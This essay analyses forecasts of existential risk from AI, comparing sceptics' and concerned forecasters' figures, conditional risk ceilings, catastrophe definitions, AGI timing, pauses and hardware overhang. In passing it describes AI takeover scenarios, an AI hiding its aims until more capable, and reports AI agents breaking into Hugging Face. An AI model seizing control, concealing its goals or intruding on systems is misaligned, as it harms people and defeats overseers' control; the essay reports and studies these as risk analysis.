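By the end, each group could state the other's main arguments well, but they still disagreed. The sceptics' median for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their figures, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. The highest sceptic finished at 2% and the lowest concerned participant at 2.4%, so the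 two groups' final forecasts did not overlap. The participants also found no question about events before 2030 that would explain much of the gap.

They agreed about AI itself, however. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that people would develop "powerful AI" by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The ceilings on the conditional risk are then:

Sceptics: 0.12% / 90% = about 0.13%

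Concerned: 20% / 88% = about 23%

To hold both figures for the same period, a sceptic must be about 99.87% confident that powerful AI will not lead to an existential catastrophe by 2100. That corresponds to odds of about 750 to 1. If the groups exchanged their figures for powerful AI, neither ceiling would change much, so almost the whole disagreement is about what happens once powerful AI exists. (As with Good Judgment's medians, the calculation is only approximate.)

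The wording of the questions helps explain how a sceptic can put the probability of AGI at 90% and the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. It can't by itself explain why the two groups' risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, because both groups answered the same questions with the same definitions.

### What the sceptics expected from powerful AI

The organisers defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It would count as achieved when more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that it existed. An AI could meet this definition without being able to do physical work such as repairing a pipe, and people could still be better at the cognitive work in fewer than 5% of those domains.

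The sceptics thought these gaps were important. They expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI to take longer to develop physical abilities than cognitive ones, and thought it would need physical abilities to gain control of resources in the physical world. Some doubted that people would use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop it by 2100 but not deploy it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or because they had agreed not to. The concerned group gave 4%.

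Limited deployment explains little by itself. Excluding futures with limited deployment still leaves the sceptics with about a 70% chance of widely deployed powerful AI, and raises the ceiling only from 0.13% to 0.17%. A bigger difference is how much the groups expected deployed AI to change the world. The sceptics gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070, compared with 43% for the concerned group. The sceptics also thought very good outcomes were less likely. They gave a 13.5% chance to a future in which people deploy powerful AI, the population does not collapse, and typical life satisfaction is above 8 out of 10, compared with 38% for the concerned group.

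The two groups differed most clearly on when they expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future. The organisers asked for the year by which AI would dominate humans at least as much as humans dominated other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". So the typical sceptic expected AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work this century, but not to dominate the world until about 350 years after 2100.

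This greatly changes the conditional risk. Suppose a sceptic gives a 5% chance that AI will displace humans in this sense by 2100. (The 5% is invented, because the organisers asked for a year, not for the chance by 2100.) If her whole 0.12% comes from those futures, the risk of catastrophe given displacement is 2.4%, about eighteen times the ceiling of 0.13%. She would then be relying mostly on AI not becoming dominant by 2100, which amounts to claiming that a stronger kind of AGI is unlikely within the period.

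The displacement question is a poor measure of danger, though. A world in which people happily follow the advice of AIs that serve their interests would count as displacement, and the question is ambiguous about people who gradually merge with AI. Some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad. The 405-year gap therefore shows how much the groups disagreed about the future power of AI, but not how much they would disagree about the danger once AI had that power.

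### Why catastrophe by 2100 seemed so unlikely

The sceptics also doubted that even a very capable AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They thought dangerous goals were possible but saw no strong reason to expect them, since few of the many goals an AI might have require killing people. One sceptic put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some of the other sceptics would find that high. The sceptics expected that if AIs caused growing harm, people would restrict them or shut them down.

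Other reasons concerned how hard it is to kill everyone and how long it might take. An AI that killed most people would still have to reach those in remote places. One sceptic, whom the organisers call Blake, asked why a practically immortal AI would hurry when it could sterilise humanity slowly. Another, called James, expected advanced AI to arrive late, take time to become misaligned, and then take a long time to kill everyone. James's view of the risk would have been "substantially different" for the twenty-second century or later.

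The conditional risk can be low for two kinds of reasons. If dangerous goals are rare and people respond well, AI is less dangerous under any definition and over any period. But if a few million people survive, or if extinction takes 150 years, the future may still be terrible even though it doesn't meet the question's conditions for a catastrophe.

The longer forecasts suggest that the sceptics had moved a good deal of danger beyond 2100. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about six severe outcomes over the next thousand years. Three are extinctions caused by AI: through human misuse, through the AI's own intention, or by accident. In the fourth, the population falls below half its 2023 level. In the other two, typical life satisfaction falls below 4 out of 10, either because people misuse AI or because AI lowers it without anyone intending that. (The median country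 scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.)

| When at least one severe outcome occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a total risk of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, rather than 30%, because each row is a separate median. The concerned group expected nearly all the risk to come before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it later.

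The similar totals make the groups look closer than they are. Of the sceptics' 7.6% before 2100, about 6.5 percentage points come from very low life satisfaction, one point from a halved population, and only about 0.06 points from extinction. The concerned group gave 12% to AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 and another 3% to AI causing it by accident. A miserable surveillance state can last for decades and then fall, so it isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe. The sceptics' 30% may therefore consist mostly of outcomes that people could recover from. We also can't easily judge how reliable any forecast for the year 3023 is, since most evidence on forecasting skill covers two years or less.

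### The million-year test

The main question defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years. A collapse meant that the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

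The organisers had first wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which covers any permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But they couldn't find satisfactory rules for deciding whether a dystopia was permanent or whether humanity's potential was gone. Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger.

The details of the definition affected individual forecasts. One sceptic started at 0.1%, then realised that a collapse before 2100 would count even if it led to extinction only in 2120 or 2220, and raised the figure to 0.3%, partly for that reason. The sceptic later worked out that an economy below $1 trillion would mean that at least 85% of people had died, and lowered the figure to 0.2%. A concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, at least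 for a time. Such a takeover could easily be permanent, so much of the reduction may be risk that the definition doesn't count.

A critic whose views are close to the concerned group's objected that the definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI takeover. In a typical takeover, he expects the economy to grow enormously and the AIs to keep some people alive. For example, AIs might kill hundreds of millions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, which would still support a very large population. Or AIs might obtain legal rights and come to own nearly everything through peaceful competition. He counts both as existential catastrophes because humanity permanently loses control of its future, though he accepts that others may find the peaceful version tolerable.

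The organisers welcomed his examples and said they wanted better definitions of AI takeover for future studies. They had already checked their result with a broader question about the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics gave 1% and the concerned group 32%. The table compares these answers with those for the main question and the six severe outcomes, all by 2100. Each ceiling is the risk divided by the group's figure for powerful AI.

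| Event by 2100 | Sceptics' risk | Concerned group's risk | Sceptics' ceiling | Concerned group's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or million-year collapse | 0.12% | 20% | 0.13% | 23% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 1% | 32% | 1.1% | 36% |
| Any of the six severe outcomes | 7.6% | 35% | 8.4% | 40% |

The check supports the organisers' view that the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive. When an event can count even if some people survive, the sceptics' estimate rises about eightfold, but the concerned group's estimate is still 32 times as high as the sceptics'. Both groups answered for the same period, so timing can't explain the remaining gap unless they also disagree about how soon AI becomes dangerous.

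But the check doesn't answer the critic completely. An AI takeover that left most people alive might not count under any of the questions in the table. If people were comfortable but had no control over their future, it could even fit the survey's outcome in which people deploy powerful AI, do not go extinct, and have moderate or high life satisfaction. Nobody asked the participants how likely they thought such a takeover was. If the sceptics thought a takeover would rarely lead to extinction or collapse, their 0.12% for those outcomes would be compatible with a much higher risk of takeover. For example, if they thought one takeover in fifty would do so, it would be compatible with a 6% risk.

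### A weak definition of AGI

A forecaster may count any AI that is good at desk work as AGI, but expect the danger to come mainly from more capable AI that can also run factories, laboratories and armies. Her figures then make the more capable AI look safer than she thinks it is.

Suppose she gives desk-work AI a 90% chance by 2100, gives the stronger AI 20%, and puts the overall risk at 1%. Dividing 1% by 90% gives a ceiling of about 1.1% on the risk if desk-work AI arrives. If the whole risk comes from the stronger AI, the risk if that AI arrives is 5%. Both figures are correct because, in 100 equally likely futures, 90 have desk-work AI, 20 of those also have the stronger AI, and one of those 20 has a catastrophe, which is 5% of the 20 and about 1.1% of the 90.

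To make her figures comparable with someone else's, she should give the probability of each kind of AI and the risk that goes with it. If the other person uses "AGI" for the stronger kind, her comparable figures are 20% and 5%. She also has to state the risk in futures with only the weaker kind, because the 5% assumes it is zero. If it is 0.5%, those 70 futures in 100 account for 0.35 percentage points of her 1% overall risk, and the risk given the stronger AI falls from 5% to 3.25%.

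### A narrow definition of catastrophe

A person may also give 80% for AGI by 2100 and 1% for human extinction from AI by then. Her probability of extinction from AI by 2100, given AGI by then, is at most 1.25%, but journalists and readers may take that figure as her view of existential catastrophe.

Suppose she also gives 0.5% to a permanent collapse with survivors, and 2.5% to a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AIs. Her overall estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe is then 4%, and the ceiling is 5%, though she is no more pessimistic than before.

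The best way to restate such a forecast is as a list of non-overlapping outcomes, each with a probability. Other people can then add up the probabilities of the outcomes that meet their own definition of catastrophe. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a comfortable retirement under AI rule would count only 1.5%, while someone who considers it a catastrophe would count the full 4%. The list lets them see that they disagree about values, not about what will happen. A single figure for either "existential catastrophe" or extinction would hide this.

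### A catastrophe date too close to AGI

Forecasters often use 2100 as the deadline for both AGI and catastrophe. If AGI arrives in 2095, that leaves only five years for a catastrophe to happen before the deadline. One that takes decades to develop would happen after 2100, so the forecast would not count it.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, with 30% before 2060 and 50% from 2060 to 2100. She thinks AGI has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. To keep the example simple, suppose she also expects any catastrophe to come exactly forty years after AGI arrives. Only AGI that arrives before 2060 can then cause a catastrophe by 2100, so her overall risk by 2100 is 10% of 30%, or 3%. Dividing 3% by 80% gives 3.75%, which is lower than the 10% chance she gives AGI of eventually leading to catastrophe.

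She can avoid the problem by giving the risk within a fixed time after AGI arrives, such as fifty years. In the example, that risk is 10% whether AGI comes in 2040 or 2095. Moving only the deadline for catastrophe to 2200 would also help, but the overall risk by 2200 would include catastrophes from AGI that arrives after 2100. Dividing that risk by the chance of AGI by 2100 would therefore give a valid but looser ceiling.

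The choice of date seems to matter for the sceptics, who thought severe outcomes more likely between 2100 and 2200 than before 2100. A 2100 deadline leaves out much less of the risk for the concerned group, which expected AI to become dominant by 2045.

### When all three apply at once

These differences multiply. The sceptics' medians give a ceiling of 0.13%, but a sceptic with the same two figures could believe all of the following:

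- AI has a 5% chance of displacing humans by 2100, and all the existential risk comes from those futures.
- Extinction and million-year collapse make up only a quarter of the permanent catastrophes that AI could cause.
- Half of the catastrophes caused by AI that becomes dominant by 2100 happen after 2100.

Counting every kind of permanent catastrophe raises her 0.12% to 0.48%. Dividing that by the 5% probability that AI displaces humans gives a 9.6% risk by 2100 if it does. Including catastrophes after 2100 doubles the risk to 19.2%. She could therefore consider a dominant AI very dangerous and still give a 90% probability to powerful AI by 2100 and 0.12% to existential catastrophe.

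The three inputs are invented, and the concerned group's figures might also rise if that group counted more kinds of catastrophe. The sceptics' answers about mass death suggest that much of their low estimate reflects confidence about this century, not just the definition. But those answers don't show how much of that confidence comes from expecting AI to stay under human control until 2100, and how much from expecting that a dominant AI would do no lasting harm. To find out, someone would have to ask the sceptics how likely AI is to displace humans by 2100 and, if it does, how likely a permanent catastrophe is within fifty years.

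## How the arrival date of AGI changes the risk

Most of the calculations so far vary either the chance of AGI or the conditional risk and hold the other fixed. In practice the two probably change together. AGI in 2035 would arrive before most governments had decided what to do about it, whereas AGI in 2085 would follow another fifty years of research and politics. A forecaster could therefore keep her chance of AGI by 2100 at 80% and still have good reason to change her estimate of the overall risk if her expected arrival date changed.

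### Adding up the risk by arrival date

To allow for this, divide the period into shorter spans, and write A₁ for "AGI first arrives in the first span", A₂ for the second, and so on. The law of total probability then gives:

P(X) = P(A₁) · P(X|A₁) + P(A₂) · P(X|A₂) + … + P(not A) · P(X|not A)

Each product except the last is the chance that AGI arrives in one span multiplied by the risk if it arrives then. The last product covers futures without AGI. The conditional risk for the whole period is the average of the risks for each span, weighted by the chance that AGI arrives in that span.

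The table uses invented figures for a forecaster who thinks early AGI is much more dangerous than late AGI. Each risk is the probability of a catastrophe within fifty years of AGI's arrival, and futures without AGI carry no risk in this example.

| Arrival of AGI | Risk if it arrives then | Chance at first | Adds to overall risk | Chance after new evidence | Adds to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
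| Early | 6% | 30% | 1.8% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Middle | 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Late | 0.5% | 20% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | 80% | 2.5% | 80% | 3.6% |

After seeing the new evidence, she expects AGI to come early in all the futures where she had expected it late. This doesn't change her 80% chance of AGI this century, but it raises the overall risk from 2.5% to 3.6%, and the conditional risk from about 3.1% to 4.5%.

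With the same three risks, the overall figure could range from 0.4%, if she put the whole 80% chance of AGI on a late arrival, to 4.8%, if she put it all on an early one. To keep the figure at 1%, she could give early AGI a chance of at most about 11%, leaving 69% for late AGI.

The forecaster Eli Lifland did this calculation with his own estimates in 2022. He put the risk at 65% if AGI arrived before 2025, 60% for 2025–2030, 55% for 2030–2040, 50% for 2040–2060 and 45% after that. Weighting these risks by his probabilities that AGI would arrive in each period (1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38%) gives 50.45%, close to the 50% he had started from.

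The arrival date affects Lifland's risk estimate much less than that of the forecaster in the table. If he moved the whole 38% he puts after 2060 to 2025–2030, his total risk would rise by only about six points. He gave a 10% chance that alignment would turn out fairly easy, in which case timing hardly matters. He gave another 20% to success mostly through hard technical work, which he thought extra years would help most. The last 20% was for success through technical work combined with strong government help and other coordination. He was unsure whether a later date would help at all in that case, because the leading developers might by then be people who didn't care about alignment.

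Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) lists a steeper decline in risk, from 28% if AGI arrives in the 2030s to 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. It also lists 50% for both 2022–2024 and 2025–2029, so that figure may only be a default value. AGI will first arrive in at most one of these spans, so nobody will be able to check the whole pattern.

### What the expert panel expects

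In a Forecasting Research Institute survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree by then, the median year for this is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Overall, this means a 20% chance by 2039, 20% between 2039 and 2050, 20% between 2050 and 2065, and 20% in the rest of the century. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

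Applying the formula would also require the risk for each of those four spans. The closest available forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 2% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's summary gives no superforecaster figures for this question.

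Neither figure is a probability of extinction. A catastrophe that just met the threshold of a tenth of humanity would kill over 800 million people today, but the survivors might well rebuild.

The scenarios also describe the state of AI in 2030, not the arrival of AGI. The rapid scenario describes something close to AGI, so the 10% is a rough guide to the danger of very early AGI. The 2% is harder to interpret because it averages over futures where AGI arrives in 2045, in 2090 or never.

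Part of the fivefold gap may therefore reflect a lower chance of AGI after slow progress. If AGI were certain in the rapid world, equally dangerous in both, and the only source of risk, its chance in the slow world would have to be 20% to explain the whole gap. That seems low for a world that has a capable AI assistant by 2030 and seventy more years to improve it. Longer exposure doesn't explain the gap either. The median expert puts the risk in the rapid world at 5% by 2050, only twenty years after the rapid scenario, which is higher than the risk in the slow world by 2100.

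In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The panel also forecast the risk of catastrophes of this size from any cause. Under rapid AI progress, the median forecast was 15%, compared with 10% from AI alone, and the median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, that share was roughly 30%. Dividing the 2% risk from AI under slow progress by 30% suggests a total risk of between 6% and 7%, so the risk from other causes looks similar in both scenarios, at about five percentage points. This estimate is rough because it combines separate medians, but it gives little sign that the experts expect rapid AI progress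 to protect people from other disasters.

### The trouble with the scenario probabilities

Weighting the risk in each scenario by the scenario's probability would give a single overall figure. The institute seems to have published those probabilities in 2025, when it reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which would leave 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk of a global catastrophe from AI is between 3.8% and 7.8%.

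Critics on an online forum noticed that the experts hadn't given those probabilities. The experts had forecast what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. Somebody who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, should forecast an average share of 26%. Somebody who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would give nearly the same answer.

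One panellist admitted to misreading the question, and others may have too, so the published 23% probably mixes vote shares with probabilities. The institute accepted the criticism and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people might never agree on which scenario had come true.

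Another complaint was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. The institute replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so a world with less progress would count as slow. That is a fair way to classify futures, but respondents estimating the risk in the slow scenario may picture the world it describes, and AI that stalled before 2030 might be less dangerous than the AI in that world.

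The criticism doesn't affect the 2% and 10%, which are forecasts of risk given each scenario. The question about AGI also asked for a probability. But without sound probabilities for the scenarios, the two risk figures can't be combined into a reliable overall figure.

### Whether extra time makes AGI safer

The main argument for preferring later AGI is that safety research takes time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this argument to each level of AI capability separately. When developers race, they spend less time at each level, so researchers have less time to study the AIs of that level before stronger ones replace them. Developers therefore reach the next level with less safety knowledge than they would have had at a slower pace. Much safety research also measures how dangerous a system is, which protects people only if developers hold back when the results are bad, and racing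 gives them strong reasons not to.

McAleese guessed that superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. Superintelligence would then carry a 33% risk in 2039 and a 7% risk in 2065. He calls both inputs very uncertain. The constant yearly reduction is also a guess. Progress may slow if the easiest problems are solved first, or speed up as researchers become able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

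He then considers the risks of delay, since a superintelligence with good goals could protect humanity from other dangers. Using Toby Ord's estimates, he puts the existential risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar continuing dangers at about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly gain from alignment research. New technologies such as engineered pathogens worry him more. Their combined risk is about 8% over the century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly. By these figures, delay is worthwhile until a further year of research reduces AI risk by less than about a tenth of a percentage point.

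These other dangers don't count towards the overall risk from AI, so a delay could lower that risk and still leave humanity worse off. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that people now alive should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. Someone who agrees may want AGI soon without believing that early AGI is safe. Bostrom leaves a second analysis, of the timing that would minimise existential risk, for future work.

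The timing of a delay may matter as much as its length. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reports Bostrom's finding that the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers could study the system itself during such a pause, which might teach them more than ten extra years before anyone knows how to build AGI. Lifland was similarly unsure whether a later AGI would leave researchers more or less time with strong AI systems.

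### Computing power and competitors

Even if a developer stops working on more capable AI, computers keep getting cheaper and more powerful, creating a surplus of computing power known as a hardware overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models its effect on a single AI lab. If computing power doesn't grow and the lab learns nothing while it waits, the pause only adds risk, equal to the length of the pause multiplied by the risk per unit of time at the capability level where the lab stopped. If computing power does grow, the lab restarts with more of it and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. The risk avoided at those levels can exceed the risk added by waiting. In the paper's worked example, the two are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and a later pause raises the overall risk.

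In that model, the overhang can make a pause safer, contrary to the usual worry. The result depends on how danger grows with speed. If AI passes through a level twice as fast and the danger per month stays the same, people are exposed for half as long, so the risk falls. But if doubling the speed more than doubles the danger per month, for example because nobody has time to examine each new system, catching up quickly after a pause adds risk. AI Futures Project has this second case in mind when it warns that computing power left unused during an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

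A delay can also bring in more competitors. McAleese expects cheaper hardware to let small teams build superintelligence, and such teams may have no safety staff and be hard for inspectors to find. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between a leading developer and a follower that needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins. After both have kept to the agreement for 24 months, the follower needs only 5.74 months, or 5.80 if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18. Cheating therefore becomes more attractive the longer the pause lasts, unless something else changes. In the model, matched safety research helps by moving the last review date that the agreement can support from about month 19 to about month 25.

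Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* accepts that an AI takeover is more likely if AGI comes soon, but adds that authoritarian countries will probably control more of the future if it comes late. For a world with rapid AI progress, the median expert on the panel gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert expected no such change. Rapid progress may therefore also increase authoritarian rule, but by changing democracies rather than by strengthening countries that are already authoritarian.

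### Why a late AGI is late

The risk at a late date also depends on what delayed AGI. A commenter on Lifland's post, who expected AGI soon, had often said that humanity would probably be fine if AGI took as long as two well-known forecasters expected. But when asked to assume that AGI would arrive in twenty years, the commenter gave a higher risk than that remark suggests. For someone who expects rapid progress, many of the futures in which AGI arrives late are strange. The commenter's example was an AI accident in 2025 that leads to a successful fifteen-year ban, until North Korea builds AGI using far cheaper computing power than developers had before the ban.

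In the first table, late AGI carried a risk of 0.5%. Suppose that figure applies only when AGI arrives late because it was technically hard to build. Suppose also that a quarter of late arrivals instead follow a ban that delayed AGI and was then broken, and that these carry a risk of 10%. The average risk for late AGI is then about 2.9%, which is higher than the 2% for the middle period. A forecaster who assumes that risk falls the later AGI arrives leaves out these cases.

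A lower risk at later dates doesn't prove that deliberately delaying AGI would reduce the risk. Late AGI might be safer because researchers had more time, which a delay would also give them. But it might instead be safer because AGI arrives late only where it is hard to build and progress is gradual, and a pause wouldn't create those conditions.

### When visible danger keeps AGI from arriving

People may also slow AI down because it looks dangerous. AGI then becomes less likely in the futures where it would do the most harm, so the futures with AGI are safer than average.

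Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI turns out to be visibly dangerous, in which case AGI would carry an 8% risk of existential catastrophe, compared with 1% otherwise. If the chance that people build AGI is 80% in either case, the overall risk is 2.2%. The table shows what happens if visible danger lowers the chance of AGI to 40%, first with the same 8% risk from any AGI that people still build, and then with a 16% risk because only careless developers carry on.

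| Response to visible danger | Chance of AGI | Overall risk | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2.2% | 2.75% |
| People halve the chance of AGI | 70% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| They halve it, but only careless developers carry on | 70% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Restraint lowers the overall risk by more than a third, while the chance of AGI falls only from 80% to 70%. So a person who has reason to expect restraint can think that AGI is fairly likely and that the risk is lower than the dangers of the technology alone would suggest. In the last row the whole gain disappears, which suggests that restraint may do no good if it binds only the careful developers.

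The expert panel expects warnings. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. If such an event occurs, both groups gave a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035, which for the experts implies about a 31% chance of an event by then. The experts' forecasts for AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2039. A serious warning before AGI therefore looks more likely than AGI without one. However, both groups most often expected the event to be an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, which might not make people fear AGI itself.

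Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panellists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would reduce the need for government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as restricting a first release because both models had already been released.

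OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the more relevant precedent because it interrupted development, not just access. Together these cases are good evidence that companies and governments will respond to danger they can see, even at some commercial cost, but much weaker evidence that the response will last long enough to lower the chance of AGI this century. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to develop the next one, and a two-week pause makes almost no difference to a forecast that runs to 2100.

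The response also has to include the dangerous projects. OpenAI paused after an attack that another company had already disclosed. An AI that hid its aims until it was much more capable would give developers no comparable reason to stop, so the chance of AGI would not fall in futures where such an AI exists.

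## Checking forecasters' figures against one another

Readers can also use the law of total probability to check a panel's published figures. If the panel gives an overall risk, a chance of AGI by some date and a risk given AGI by that date, readers can solve for the risk if AGI does not arrive by then. A negative answer means that the figures contradict each other. An answer higher than the risk with AGI is possible but odd.

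The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and a follow-up survey of its participants provide enough figures for such a test. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results reflect what they believed then.

### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' predictions. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and could win prizes for good explanations. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the results on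 AGI.

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants mostly looked for evidence that supported their existing views, because no one could soon prove their forecasts about the distant future wrong. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

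In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview from Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, calls the experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. According to reader comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. Readers also report there that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Karger thinks the dropouts matter less for the final medians than for measuring persuasion, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts.

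The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on questions with answers by 2024 or 2030. A payment due in 2100 would not motivate forecasters, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Karger describes a separate experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-range questions. People whose pay depended on matching superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people whose pay depended on the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than unpaid forecasters.

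The tournament's headline figures for 2100 are mainly participants' own beliefs, which they were not paid to get right. Participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, according to Hadshar. These participants may be better forecasters, but superforecasters' advantage in predicting answers came from predicting one another's, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

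### A ceiling of half a per cent

The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction. Its AGI question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The table divides the median forecast for extinction from AI by the median forecast for AGI at each date.

| By | Superforecasters: extinction | AGI | Ceiling | AI experts: extinction | AGI | Ceiling |
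|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 20.5% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 46% | 2.4% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 74.8% | 0.5% | 3% | 87% | 3.4% |

A superforecaster with the median figures for 2100 must be about 99.5% confident that AGI will not lead to extinction by then. The requirement is weaker for a global catastrophe. Superforecasters put the probability of one at 2.13%, so its probability if AGI is developed can be at most about 2.8%.

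The superforecasters' upper bound on the probability of extinction is fifty times higher for 2100 than for 2030. We would expect part of this increase if AI takes time to cause extinction.

These divisions are less reliable than they look. The question about extinction by 2100 had answers from 88 superforecasters, but at most 32 superforecasters and only five AI experts answered the one about AGI.

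### The check

Between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers sent participants a further survey, with no team discussions or payments for accuracy. It defined AGI economically, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. The median forecast among 78 superforecasters was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200.

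To compare like with like, the overall risk should come from the same people. Those 78 had a tournament median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, not the 0.38% of the full group. The calculation is then:

Futures with AGI by 2070: 13% × 1% = 0.13 percentage points

All other futures: 0.225 − 0.13 = 0.095 percentage points

Risk in those other futures: 0.095 / 87 = about 0.11%

The figures are consistent with each other. Someone who accepted them would think extinction from AI by 2100 is about nine times as likely if AGI arrives by 2070 as if it doesn't. The risk in the second case could come from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100 rather than from weaker AI.

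This test is easy to pass, since any overall risk from 0.13% to 87.13% would give a possible answer. If we also assume that early AGI makes extinction more likely, the range narrows to between 0.13% and 1%, which still includes the superforecasters' 0.225%.

The 23 AI experts who answered the survey gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives. Their overall figure for extinction was 2%.

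Futures with AGI by 2070: 20% × 6% = 1.2 percentage points

All other futures: 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 percentage points

Risk in those other futures: 0.8 / 80 = 1%

These figures are also consistent with one another. In both groups, AGI by 2070 accounts for roughly 60% of the overall risk, but its contribution is about nine times as large for the experts (1.2 percentage points against 0.13). The experts' probability of AGI is about 1.5 times as high, and their estimate of the risk given AGI is six times as high. So even with AGI defined as a replacement for human labour, the groups disagree mostly about what happens after it arrives.

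Superforecasters and experts also differ about timing. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk by 2200 is three times their estimate for 2100, while the experts' estimate rises only from 6% to 7%.

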